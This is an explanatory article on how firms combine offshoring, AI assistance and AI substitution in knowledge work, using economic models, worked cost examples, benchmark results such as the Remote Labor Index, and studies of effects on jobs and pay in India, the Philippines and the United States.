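# Offshoring and AI substitution in knowledge work: how firms combine them to cut costs, and what this does to pay

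## What offshoring, AI substitution and wage structure mean in office work

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information or judgement, such as programming, accounting, legal drafting or customer support. Much of its cost is pay. Since the 1990s, companies in rich countries have cut that cost by sending some of the work to countries with lower wages, above all India and the Philippines. Since about 2023, they have also been able to give the work to AI, or to a lower-paid worker who uses AI. Many firms now do several of these things in the same year, sometimes in the same department, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed anyone's job or pay.

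### Offshoring and outsourcing

People often use the two words as if they meant the same, but offshoring is about place and outsourcing is about the employer. A firm offshores when it moves work to another country, whether its own staff do the work there or a supplier does. It outsources when it buys work from another company, at home or abroad, instead of employing the people who do it. A grid in UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2004* (2004), a United Nations survey of foreign investment, crosses the two distinctions. With one example in each cell it looks like this:

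| | The firm's own staff | A supplier's staff |
|---|---|---|
| **At home** | A US company runs its back office from a small Midwestern town | US doctors send their dictated notes to a small local transcription firm |
| **Abroad** | Bank of America opens its own office in Hyderabad | Bank of America buys software development from Infosys in Bangalore |

Dossani and Kenney (2003), in *Lift and Shift*, an interview study of 46 back-office operations in India, report that American companies moved call centres and back offices out of expensive cities well before they looked at India. The companies probably saved 20% to 30% on labour and land together, but small towns had too few workers for a large operation. Although the companies were looking for cheaper labour, these moves were not offshoring because the work stayed in the country.

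Bank of America is an example of both lower cells. It first bought software development from two Indian suppliers, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. In 2004 it announced a wholly owned affiliate in Hyderabad, with at least 1,000 staff by mid-2005, to do back-office work for its American units. Such an office is a global capability centre (GCC), which a multinational owns and staffs to do work for the rest of the group. In older writing, the same arrangement is called "captive" offshoring.

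Some suppliers abroad are foreign-owned, such as ACS, an American firm that processed data in Ghana for clients in health care and insurance. In 2004, as UNCTAD pointed out, most offshoring still took place among developed countries, and Ireland had a quarter of the world market for offshored IT and related services. But offshoring matters most for pay when the wage gap between the two countries is wide.

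### Tasks and jobs

A firm seldom moves or automates a whole job at once. It usually divides the job into tasks, which are units of work it can assign separately. Dossani and Kenney use the example of handling a customer complaint. Someone has to understand the complaint, classify it, decide what to do, do it, and follow up to check that the problem is solved. One support agent may do all five tasks, but a company could also have software classify the complaint, a person in Manila investigate it, and a supervisor in Ohio decide whether to give a refund.

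Some jobs can be split between locations more easily than others. Dossani and Kenney imagine a process that is 70% web or database research and 30% direct dealing with clients. The firm can send the research abroad only if it can separate it from the client work. Sometimes the law requires part of a job to be done in the client's country. An accountant overseas can prepare the books, for example, but a certified accountant in the client's country may still have to sign them off. Each split also adds a coordination cost, which is the extra cost of explaining, waiting for, checking and correcting work done at a distance, and of managing the people who do it.

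AI does not always require a job to be split up in the same way. The person who meets the clients can also use an AI tool to do the research, so one person keeps all the tasks but spends fewer hours on them. Estimates of AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, are therefore not enough to predict what will happen to its jobs. An occupation with an exposure of 70% might lose most of its jobs, keep them all and get through more work, or hand them to people with less training.

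### Three ways to replace an expensive employee

If a firm has an experienced employee on a high salary and wants the same output for less money, it has three basic options besides cutting that employee's pay.

A firm can hire a similar person in a cheaper country. It saves the difference in pay, minus the cost of coordination. The worker abroad may be just as skilled as the one at home, but a different local labour market sets the wage.

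A firm can hire a less experienced person, perhaps in the same building, to do the task with AI help, an arrangement called AI assistance. The saving comes from the pay gap between experience levels, and depends on how much of a senior employee's advantage the AI can give a junior one. If the AI supplies most of that advantage, the result is commoditisation of labour, in which output depends less on who does the job and workers become interchangeable. Other technologies, such as call-centre scripts, can have a similar effect.

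A firm can also use AI substitution, in which AI does a task that a person was paid to do, with or without human checking. Large companies have begun to describe their job cuts in these terms. Oracle wrote in its annual filing that its use of AI technologies had led to "reductions to our workforce" and may lead to more, according to *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as AI Reshapes Workforce* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS. Its headcount fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to May 2026. Oracle attributed only some of the cuts to AI, and its heavy spending on data centres gave it another reason to save on payroll. The link to AI is less clear at Uber, which cut nearly 10% of its customer service staff while it reorganised around AI, according to IANS's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026). The timing alone does not establish that AI now does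 the work of the people who left, though that is a natural guess.

Whether AI helps junior staff or replaces them depends on how autonomous it is, and AI has been growing more autonomous. *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, an article in the business school magazine IESE Insight, explains the difference using the work of the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs. An AI assistant narrows the knowledge gap between novices and their managers, so novices gain. An AI that can finish a long task by itself may replace the least knowledgeable workers and make the most knowledgeable ones more productive.

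Firms can also combine offshoring with AI. A company that hires a junior worker in Manila and gives her an AI assistant saves money because wages are lower there and because junior staff earn less than experienced staff. Another might let AI write the first draft and pay someone in Hyderabad to check it. But AI can also replace offshore work. If it handles most support requests, the company may prefer to keep the few remaining agents close to the customer and cut the offshore team.

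Work that has already moved abroad may be among the easier work to automate. To transfer a process abroad, a firm has to study it closely and script the transfer, and Dossani and Kenney found that the firm often drops or simplifies steps along the way. Instructions clear enough for a new team on another continent are probably partway to instructions that software can follow. This link to automation is an inference from Dossani and Kenney's account, which was not about AI.

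Job cuts at the law firm Clifford Chance show how offshoring and AI substitution can overlap. In October 2025 the firm told 550 London employees in finance, HR and technology that it would cut 50 posts and change another 35, according to Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) lists the firm's reasons as greater use of AI, shifting demand, and more work going to lower-cost offices. The firm had been preparing for both AI use and offshoring. The trade magazine Legal Business counts around 60 staff in Delhi and Hyderabad and a legal hub in Warsaw that opened in 2024. The firm has also had its own AI platform since 2023. It has a cheaper office in Newcastle too, but moving work there is relocation within the UK, not offshoring. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 50 posts went to AI and how many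 to Warsaw or Delhi.

### Wage structure and wage compression

Wage structure is how pay differs by experience, skill, occupation, employer and country. Wage compression is a narrowing of those differences within a particular group. A claim of compression has to name the group, because pay differences can narrow within one group while widening in a larger group that contains it.

An invented economy of two customer support agents and two lawyers illustrates this. When AI arrives, it helps juniors in both occupations do what only seniors could do before. Demand for lawyers also happens to rise.

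| Worker | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Junior support agent | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Senior support agent | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Junior lawyer | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior lawyer | $140,000 | $150,000 |

The pay gap between senior and junior workers halves in both occupations, from $20,000 to $10,000 in support and from $40,000 to $20,000 in law. Anyone who studied only one occupation would correctly report wage compression. But the average lawyer's pay advantage over the average support agent grows from $80,000 to $105,000, and the gap between the lowest and highest wages grows from $110,000 to $120,000.

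Economists often measure the spread of pay by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When the occupations are of equal size, as they are here, it splits neatly in two:

total variance = average variance within occupations + variance of the occupations' average pay

With pay in thousands of dollars, the part within occupations falls from 250 to 62.5, while the part between them rises from 1,600 to about 2,756, so the total rises from 1,850 to about 2,819. The same can happen across borders. Pay for accountants in London and Manila may converge while inequality grows within both countries.

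Worker rent is the part of a wage that exceeds what the worker could earn in the next best job. If the senior support agent could get $38,000 elsewhere, then $12,000 of the original $50,000 was rent. The $10,000 the agent lost after the change was all rent, and only $2,000 of rent is left. Because of the original rent, the firm could cut the agent's pay by up to $12,000 before the agent had reason to leave.

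### How office work reached India and the Philippines

Software work moved offshore before back-office work did. In the early 1970s, according to Dossani and Kenney (2006) in *The Next Wave of Globalization*, Indian engineers at first moved to customers' sites in rich countries. By the mid-1980s, software was being written in India for export. Back-office work moved more slowly, partly because so much of it was on paper. In the 1980s, airlines flew used ticket stubs to Ireland or India for processing.

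Several changes in the 1990s made it easier to offshore office work. Managers took up "re-engineering", which meant breaking a business process into steps, standardising them and asking where each would cost least. Companies scanned their paper documents, so they no longer had to send them by plane. Large firms also replaced their home-made systems with standard software packages. A worker in Bangalore could then learn a package without knowing which company would want the skill, and employers abroad could find people who were already trained. Then the internet boom left the world with far more undersea fibre-optic cable than it needed, and the price of sending data fell.

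From 1993, General Electric, Citicorp, HSBC, American Express and others began to move business services to India. Later in the decade, a few multinationals tried the same with payroll, order fulfilment and customer care, mostly in India but also in the Philippines. Multinationals were central to back-office offshoring from early on. The usual account, that Indian suppliers came first and the multinationals' own offices followed, therefore fits back-office work less well than it fits Bank of America or software, where it is fairly accurate. By March 2003, India had 171,500 people doing back-office work for foreign customers, up from 106,500 a year before, and the work brought in $2.375 billion.

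The resulting division of labour was never as clean as IESE Insight's summary, which puts routine knowledge work in emerging economies and complex problem-solving in advanced ones. When Dossani and Kenney returned to India in 2004 and 2005, they found companies also sending research and development, design and actuarial analysis there.

Both industries are now very large. The latest figures come mainly from their trade associations:

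| Country and period | Group | Staff | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, year to March 2026 (estimate) | Whole technology industry | 5.95 million | $315 billion |
| India, same year | GCCs only | 2.36 million | $98.4 billion |
| Philippines, 2025 | Whole IT and business-process industry | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion |
| Philippines, 2025 | GCCs only | 270,000 | $8.7 billion |

The GCC rows overlap with the rows above them, so adding them together would double-count. India's revenue figure comes from Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), and the matching headcount from Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. About $246 billion of the revenue is exports; the rest comes from customers inside India. The total includes $21 billion of hardware, and Nasscom has just revised the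 previous year's figure from $282.6 billion to $297 billion, so these figures are best treated as good approximations. *India's Technology Services* (2026), from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, gives a lower figure of about $265 billion, based on 2025 data. It estimates that the sector makes up nearly 7% of GDP and that almost 60% of its exports go to the United States.

India and the Philippines differ in who employs the workers. Nasscom-Zinnov's *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026) counts 2,117 GCCs in India, and if its headcount is on the same basis as the industry total, they employ about two in five of the industry's workers. Their number has grown by 32% since the 2021 financial year, and nearly half of the new ones had AI as a core focus from the start, according to Nasscom's *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026). In the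 Philippines, suppliers still do 75% to 80% of the business, according to *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) from IBPAP, the industry association.

India and the Philippines also do different kinds of work. IT services and engineering research bring in about two thirds of the Indian industry's revenue, and business-process work less than a fifth. The Philippine industry, which had 1.15 million workers in 2016, has grown mostly through telephone and back-office work. AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, attributes 83% of the industry's revenue and 89% of its jobs in 2024 to contact-centre services, and says this concentration makes the industry vulnerable to automation. IBPAP's figures for 2025 give almost the same shares, but its category also includes accounting, human resources and content moderation, so not all of the 1.68 million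 people in it answer phones.

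## How a firm chooses between local staff, foreign staff and AI for a task

A worker abroad may cost a quarter as much per hour, but a task can take more hours at a distance because of the extra coordination. A widely used economic model of offshoring rests on this trade-off. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2008, line up all the tasks in a production process from the easiest to do abroad to the hardest. A task that takes one hour at home takes β × t(i) hours abroad. The term t(i) is specific to task i, while β is common to all tasks and falls when communications improve. Multiplied together they give the coordination factor, which is never below 1. If w is the hourly wage at home and w* the hourly wage abroad, the firm sends task i abroad when

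w > β × t(i) × w*

With a local wage of $80 and a foreign wage of $20, the firm sends every task with a coordination factor below 4 abroad and keeps those above 4 at home. A task with a factor of exactly 4 costs the same in both places.

The rule does not depend on how much skill a task needs. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite workers in India who read X-rays and prepare tax forms, and both jobs take training. They assume that the coordination factor is the same in a firm's own foreign office as at a foreign supplier, so their model explains offshoring but not outsourcing.

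### Why pay at home can rise

If β falls, more tasks go abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg show that the home workers who used to do those tasks may then earn more rather than less, because three effects act on their pay at once.

The labour-supply effect is the one most people think of. When firms offshore tasks or give them to AI, the workers who did them need other work, and their wage may have to fall before employers hire them all.

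The relative-price effect comes from the goods market. Cheaper offshoring cuts costs most in industries that use a lot of the type of labour being offshored. Those industries produce more, so the relative price of their output falls, which usually lowers the wage for that type of labour.

The productivity effect raises pay. When β falls, a firm saves money on all the tasks it already has abroad, much as if this type of worker had become more productive. It then pays to expand, and expansion means hiring more of these workers for the tasks that are still done at home. In symbols:

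% change in w = −(% change in Ω) + μ₁ × (% change in p) − μ₂ × dI / (1 − I)

Here Ω is the average cost of doing the tasks, as a fraction of the cost of doing them all at home. The relative price of labour-intensive goods is p, the share of tasks done abroad is I, and dI is the increase in that share. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ depend on the kind of economy, and either can be zero.

In an invented example, local staff cost $80 per task and foreign staff cost $20 multiplied by a coordination factor, which rises evenly from 2 for the easiest task to 6 for the hardest. The firm sends half its tasks abroad, where they cost $60 on average. Better communications then cut every factor by 10%. This saves $6 on each task already abroad, or $3 averaged over all tasks. The firm also moves another 11% of its tasks abroad, but these are so close to break-even that moving them saves only 44 cents averaged over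 all tasks. The newly moved tasks therefore account for all the new displacement but only a small part of the savings.

How offshoring changes the wage depends on the economy. In a small country that makes two goods with two kinds of labour and takes world prices as given, only the productivity effect operates, so the wage must rise. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg use this case as a teaching device. In a large country, the relative-price effect can cancel the gain. In a country that makes only one good, the labour-supply effect also operates, and the first offshoring always lowers the wage because the firm has no work abroad yet to save on. Later offshoring can raise the wage. This is more likely when much of the work is already abroad, when the difficulty of moving the remaining tasks rises steeply, when firms can easily swap one kind of labour for another, and when the affected workers make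 up a large part of total cost.

Most of the paper is about low-skilled work, but its argument also applies to accountants and programmers. If their tasks become easier to send abroad, the productivity effect supports their pay, while the other two effects, where they occur, hurt them and help less skilled workers.

The argument holds only if the firm receives the savings. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg illustrate this by contrasting offshoring with immigration. If it became cheaper for the same foreign workers to move to the rich country, employers there would still pay them the going local wage, so the migrants would keep the savings.

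It also depends on β falling for tasks that are already abroad, and AI may not lower it for those tasks. A translation tool might let a team in Brazil handle English-language client emails for the first time, yet do nothing for the payroll work that the firm has had in Hyderabad for years. The firm would then displace some home workers without saving anything on its older offshore tasks. The model also leaves out worker rents, so firms in it never move a job merely because the person doing it is overpaid. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg wanted to measure the three effects but thought the trade data of the time were badly suited to it. Their paper shows that offshoring can raise pay at home, but not that it has done so.

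### Adding AI to the comparison

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg did not consider AI, but their rule extends to it easily. The illustration that follows is not from the literature, and its numbers are invented. Let k stand for the whole coordination factor of a task and h for the hours the task takes at home. The task costs h × w at home and h × k × w* abroad, so offshoring it saves

h × (w − k × w*)

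AI can lower both the cost of coordinating with offshore staff (k) and the hours of human work a task takes (h). It lowers k when it translates a message, answers an offshore worker's question while the client is asleep, or catches an error before a manager has to. It lowers h when it does part of the task. A lower k makes offshoring more attractive, but a lower h means the firm saves less by moving the task abroad, because there are fewer hours to pay for.

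If wages stay at $80 and $20 and AI reduces k from 2.5 to 1.5, the saving per hour of home work rises from $30 to $50. The table covers a task that originally took ten hours, assuming that AI removes the same share of hours in both countries and costs almost nothing to use.

| | Home hours | Cost at home | Cost abroad | Saving from offshoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (k = 2.5) | 10 | $800 | $500 | $300 |
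| AI removes no hours (k = 1.5) | 10 | $800 | $300 | $500 |
| AI removes 20% | 8 | $640 | $240 | $400 |
| AI removes 40% | 6 | $480 | $180 | $300 |
| AI removes 60% | 4 | $320 | $120 | $200 |

Offshoring saves more per task than before only if AI removes less than 40% of the hours. This threshold depends heavily on how much AI helps with coordination. If k fell only to 2.3, the hourly saving would be $34 and the threshold would be about 12%.

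### Set-up costs and volume

Offshoring is cheaper in every row of the table, so the firm would choose it in each case if moving work were free. But moving work usually means finding an office or a supplier, writing instructions, training people, and paying two teams during the handover. *Offshoring and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti, 2015) includes a cost of moving in its model. A firm pays once to set up production abroad and then needs extra labour for every unit it makes there. It moves only if the total saving is larger than the set-up cost.

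Suppose the firm expects to need the ten-hour task 1,000 times, and that moving it abroad costs $250,000. Before AI, offshoring saves $300,000 in total, so the firm moves the work. If AI removes 20% of the hours, offshoring saves $400,000 and the case for moving the work is stronger. If AI removes 60%, offshoring saves only $200,000 and the firm keeps the work at home, even though each hour of work sent abroad would save more than it did before AI.

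A firm that moved the work years ago cannot get its $250,000 back, so it has no reason to return as long as w is greater than k × w*. It might still close a small foreign site to save the rent and the manager's salary. AI could therefore stop new offshoring well before it leads firms to bring back work they have already moved.

The calculation also changes if the firm buys more of the work once it is cheaper. At a saving of $200 per task, 1,250 tasks would cover the set-up cost. An extra task counts as a full $200 saving only if the firm would have paid the new home cost of $320 for it. If a task is worth only $200 to the firm, it won't pay to have it done at home, and sending it abroad for $120 gains the firm $80.

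AI may also do the extra work itself. LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026), an article in a trade publication for software managers, describes how the developer Patrick Husting used AI coding tools to rewrite part of an app for horse riders. Husting had hired offshore developers for 15 years, but the app earned too little to pay one for this job, and without AI the old version would have stayed in use for years. The volume of work therefore rose, but none of it went to offshore workers. Around the same time, Husting turned away an offshore developer of ten years' standing who had asked for more projects. This is only one person's experience, but OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Demand for some work is evidently growing, though these may be new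 kinds of project rather than larger orders of the old kind.

Workers abroad need a bigger rise in volume than the firm does. Before AI, the ten-hour task took 25 hours abroad, because k was 2.5. With k at 1.5 and 60% of the original hours gone, it takes six hours, so the firm would have to buy more than four times as many tasks to keep the same number of people busy. Better coordination alone would cut the time abroad from 25 hours to 15, even if AI removed none of the original ten. An improvement that makes offshoring more attractive to the client can therefore reduce employment in the country that receives the work.

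### Paying for AI and a reviewer

The firm can also have AI do the whole task and pay a person only to check it. Suppose the AI run costs a, the check costs v, and the result is good enough with probability p. If it is not, the firm falls back on its cheapest human option, which costs B. On average it then spends a + v + (1 − p) × B, and trying AI first is worthwhile when

a + v < p × B

If an AI run costs $20 and checking the result takes half an hour of an $80-an-hour employee's time, each attempt costs $60. To break even, AI has to succeed only 7.5% of the time if a local employee would otherwise do the task for $800, and 20% of the time if an offshore team would do it for $300.

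This assumes that the reviewer spots every failure. Some will get through, and in legal or accounting work one missed error could cost more than all the savings. Checking is also a task with its own coordination factor. A firm can send it abroad if the reviewer needs only a checklist, but probably not if the reviewer needs to know the client.

Checking takes less time per step when AI does several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps, the data scientist checks only the draft report, which takes no longer than if AI had only written the draft. Adding a step to such a chain requires no extra checking, but it raises the risk of failure. If each step went right 95% of the time, all three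 would go right about 86% of the time.

A firm can therefore gain by giving AI a step that a person does better, because a person in the middle would break the chain of AI steps and add another check. Demirer and colleagues found patterns that fit this in documented business processes. AI tends to do neighbouring steps, and firms use it for fewer of the steps it could do when those steps are scattered through a process. They found the same for whole occupations, but that evidence is weaker because a language model had to supply the order of the tasks.

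The idea probably also applies to offshoring. A team in Hyderabad might fetch and analyse the data for a report that a data scientist in London writes. Once AI can turn raw data into a draft, the London office has a reason to take back both of Hyderabad's steps, even if the team there does them cheaply and well. A firm would miss this if it compared the costs of each task separately.

### Written instructions help both offshoring and automation

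Codification means writing a task down clearly enough that someone who has never met the team can do it. This lowers k, and Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite two earlier arguments for why it makes work easier to offshore. Levy and Murnane argued that people misunderstand each other less over routine tasks, which follow clear rules. Leamer and Storper contrasted information that people can write down with tacit knowledge, which depends on knowing one another and on shared experience. Written steps also let headquarters check from a distance whether staff have followed them.

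Offshoring a task also lowers the cost of automating it later. Unlike conventional software, which needs explicit rules, today's AI models can often work from examples or a loosely worded request. But a firm still has to say what it wants, supply the right files and decide what counts as acceptable. A process that has run in Hyderabad for five years probably has instructions, a quality checklist, a record of common mistakes and thousands of finished cases. The firm paid for all this to make remote work possible, and can reuse it to set up and test an AI system.

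The evidence that offshored work is going to AI first is still thin. LeadDev's account fits the idea, since Husting's offshore developers did jobs such as back-end programming, where one program has to respond to another in a fixed format. Lauren Thomas, an economist at the employment platform Deel, told LeadDev that the number of software jobs was still growing, but that the share sent abroad was flat or falling. Deel had seen offshore roles fall for general software developers and rise for AI developers. One start-up, Reprise, chose a team in Ukraine and Poland because it had already built similar AI systems for other clients, expertise that a comparison of hourly costs leaves out.

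### Cheap foreign labour can delay automation

Offshoring also weakens the incentive to automate. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 tasks done, and an AI system costs $400,000 to set up plus $100 per task, including the check. If local staff would otherwise do each task for $800, the system saves $700,000 before the setup cost, so it pays for itself. If an offshore team would do each task for $300, the system saves only $200,000 before the setup cost, and the firm loses money on it.

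Acemoglu and colleagues use the iPod to make a related argument. Without cheap assembly workers abroad, Apple might have designed iPods that needed less unskilled labour, because such labour was expensive in America. But some models might also have been unprofitable, and Apple would then have needed fewer engineers and designers. Offshoring can therefore encourage innovation that favours either low-skilled or skilled workers. It creates a bigger market for technologies that low-skilled workers use, but it also raises the price of what skilled workers produce, which makes technologies for them more profitable.

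In the case they consider most realistic, more offshoring pushes innovation towards skilled workers while offshoring is still expensive and rare, and favours technologies for the less skilled only once it is cheap and common. This gives limited support to the claim that cheap foreign labour holds back automation. Their model covers which workers new technology helps and does not include machines that replace people. They also find that when offshoring first gets easier, firms spend their money on moving existing production and innovation stops for a while, but in the long run offshoring and innovation reinforce each other.

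Apple would have had to pay for the design of a labour-saving iPod itself, whereas the developer of a general AI model spreads the cost of building it over all its customers, who pay by the amount of text they process. Low wages in Manila therefore mainly discourage the individual firm from paying to connect the model to its own systems, and do little to discourage the developer from building it. Codifying the work makes that connection cheaper. So cheap labour seems more likely to delay the automation of offshore work than to prevent it, and the delay is probably shortest where the work is best documented.

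### How much freelance work AI can do alone

The chance that AI succeeds alone, p, has changed very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 240 freelance projects, including product design, architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The researchers gave AI agents the written brief and input files for each project. Three human evaluators then compared each result with a paid professional's finished work and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

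In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met the standard on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. All the projects came with written instructions, so codifying the work was not enough to make it automatable.

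The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score by mid-2026 was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. The rise since 2025 is due partly to better models and partly to the resources agents were given. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI to criticise its drafts.

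It also raised the amount that models could spend. The average AI attempt cost $2.34 in 2025. By mid-2026, the spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. These figures allow a rough comparison of AI and people.

In 2025 an evaluator took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a result, which would have cost about $15 at $80 an hour. The attempt and the check together would have cost less than $18 per project. But the projects that the AI agent Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or less than $8 per project attempted, so a client who tried AI first on every project would have lost money.

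At a success rate of 41.3%, whether it is worth trying AI first depends on the cost of the project. Suppose an attempt costs the full $150 and the check takes half an hour, for $190 in total. The average project in the index cost $633, so trying AI first would save $261 on average, more than the $190 spent. For the median project, which cost $200, it would save only $83, less than the $190. This calculation assumes that success is equally likely on cheap and expensive projects, which is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer.

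The freelancers in the index were also cheap, at about $22 an hour for an average project of 28.9 hours. A local employee at $80 an hour would have cost $2,312 for the same project, and trying AI first would then save $955 on average, about five times the cost of trying it. The same AI therefore saves much more for a firm that uses expensive local staff than for one that already hires cheap labour.

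For now, people have to check AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.3%, and it rated Claude Opus 4.8 more than twice as high as they did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen, but a reviewer could discover this only by opening the file. Such checks will probably take longer as the obvious mistakes disappear.

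The index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues left out anything that requires contact with clients, teamwork, an open-ended role or access to a client's live systems. Those rules exclude most of what employees of global capability centres do, as well as the contact-centre work that provides most of the jobs in the Philippine industry. AI could do worse on such work than its score suggests. They also left out back-end programming, because their evaluators could not easily judge it on a web page, and most legal work, because of personal data. They dropped content writing because AI could already do much of it, which lowers the score. The 41.3% is therefore not an estimate of the share of knowledge work, or of jobs, that AI can take over.

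The scoring is also all or nothing. A result with one unusable file counts as a failure, even if a freelancer could fix it in an hour and save two days of work. The index measures AI substitution for whole projects and provides little information about AI assistance, which may already be cutting the hours on many projects that AI cannot finish alone.

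## What earlier offshoring of software and back-office work did to jobs and pay

In the mid-2000s, some economists expected a huge amount of office work to leave rich countries. Alan Blinder, an economist at Princeton, called the change a third industrial revolution and estimated that between 22% and 29% of American jobs could be done from abroad. That was 30 to 40 million of the country's roughly 138 million payroll jobs in 2007.

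Blinder scored each occupation from 0 to 100, mainly by whether the worker has to be near a particular place in the United States. Financial analysts scored 77 and insurance sales agents 0. Other researchers reached similar totals with different methods. Jensen and Kletzer reasoned that an occupation clustered in a few American cities must already serve customers at a distance, and their total was 28%, according to a draft of *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (Liu and Trefler, 2017). Later studies measured what offshoring did and found much smaller effects on total employment and average pay, although some workers lost a great deal.

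### Which office jobs grew and which shrank

Crinò (2010), in *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, estimated how demand for more than 100 US occupations responded to service imports between 1997 and 2006. Crinò's 2007 working paper of the same title, whose data end in 2002, expresses the effects as numbers of jobs. It measures an industry's service offshoring as imported services' share of everything the industry buys except energy. This share rose on average from 2.5% to 5.4% in five years. Crinò then calculated how many people would have worked in each type of occupation in 2002 if the share had stayed at its 1997 level.

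Offshoring raised employment by 2% in occupations whose average worker had at least a bachelor's degree. It lowered employment by 0.1% in occupations at the level of a two-year college degree, and by 0.4% in those that needed less education. Offshoring therefore favoured skilled workers overall, but at every skill level it reduced employment in occupations whose work was routine, impersonal and easy to transmit, and tended to raise it in complex jobs that could not be moved abroad.

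Offshoring might raise skilled employment partly by making new projects affordable. Crinò repeats an example from the economist Jagdish Bhagwati and colleagues. A Virginia software company wanted to help biotech firms use human genome data, but the project would have lost money if Americans had written all the code. Its Indian subsidiary wrote most of it, the business succeeded, and the company ended up with six engineers in the United States for each one in India. This example shows the productivity effect from Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model at a single firm, though advocates of offshoring tend to choose their most favorable cases.

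The estimates have two weaknesses. Of the 144 industries in the working paper, 135 are in manufacturing, so it covers a car maker's accountants better than a bank's. And because the government did not publish service imports by industry, Crinò had to assume that each industry's share of these imports stayed the same after 1997. Even so, offshoring would have to be many times more harmful than estimated to explain the loss of almost 1.5 million white-collar jobs between 1997 and 2002, a period that included the end of the internet boom.

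### What happened to the people who did the work

When a programmer loses her job and becomes a lower-paid support agent, total office employment stays the same. Liu and Trefler (2019), in the published version of *A sorted tale of globalization*, therefore followed individuals. For the years 1996 to 2007, they compared people's answers to the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey, in one March with their answers a year later. They linked each occupation to the type of service it produces, such as computing or finance, and to American imports of that service from China and India.

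The table gives Liu and Trefler's estimates of the effect of ten years of rising imports. Moving "down" means moving to an occupation that pays less on average.

| What happened to white-collar workers | Without the rise in imports | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved down | 21% | 28% |
| Moved up | 17% | 23% |
| Unemployed | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The unemployment estimate is imprecise. Average earnings fell by only 1%, but they fell by 15% for people who moved down and by 47% for those who became unemployed. The 47% is a fall in annual earnings, so it includes months without pay. The 15% and 47% figures cover a single year, so we can't tell from them how long the losses lasted.

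Upward moves rose as well as downward ones, so competition from India and China seems to have made white-collar careers less stable. Sales of American services to the two countries partly offset the effect on switching and unemployment.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because they changed a good deal before publication. In the 2017 draft, downward moves rose by 3.4 percentage points rather than the published 7, upward moves by less than one point rather than 6, and average earnings fell by 2.3% rather than 1%. In that draft, Liu and Trefler also found no sign that switching had risen more in occupations that firms could offshore than in those they could not. The effect appears only in comparisons among services whose imports grew at different speeds.

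It is also hard to tell how much of a switcher's loss comes from the switch itself. In the raw data, people who moved down entered occupations that paid about 22% less for someone with the same education and experience, but their own pay fell by only about 13%. They may have been among the lower earners in their old occupation, or they may have taken valuable skills with them. People who leave a well-paid occupation lose the extra pay if it was a premium unrelated to their ability, but keep much of it if the occupation paid well because able people chose it. A 2011 version of the paper estimated the loss at about 14% assuming workers did not sort themselves by ability in this way, and found a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero assuming they did. By 2017 Liu and Trefler got similar losses from two methods with different assumptions, which makes the 15% easier to believe.

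The trade figures cover only purchases from unaffiliated foreign firms, so they would include Bank of America's payments to Infosys but not work done in its own Hyderabad office. By 2005 six developing countries, including China and India, still supplied only about 6% of American imports of white-collar services.

### Inside firms with their own offices in India

Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *Now IT's Personal*, studied the offices that Liu and Trefler's trade figures leave out. They used profiles on a professional networking site to find which American companies employed IT staff in India. They followed each firm's mix of IT jobs from 1995 to 2006 using a careers site's work histories for about 500,000 IT workers in the United States, more than a tenth of the country's total.

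In 1995, firms that later had a centre in India had a similar mix of IT jobs in the US to firms that did not. By 2006, the share of US-based IT staff in easily offshored jobs, such as programming, had fallen by 8 percentage points in firms with an Indian centre and risen by 3 points in firms without one. The firms with centres had moved towards jobs such as managing projects, selling to clients and maintaining machines on site.

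The hourly share of their IT staff was also 2 to 3 percentage points lower, equal to about a sixth of all hourly IT jobs. Many hourly workers are contractors. The main reason for the drop was that contractors mostly did the kind of technical work that was easiest to send abroad, not that they are cheap to let go.

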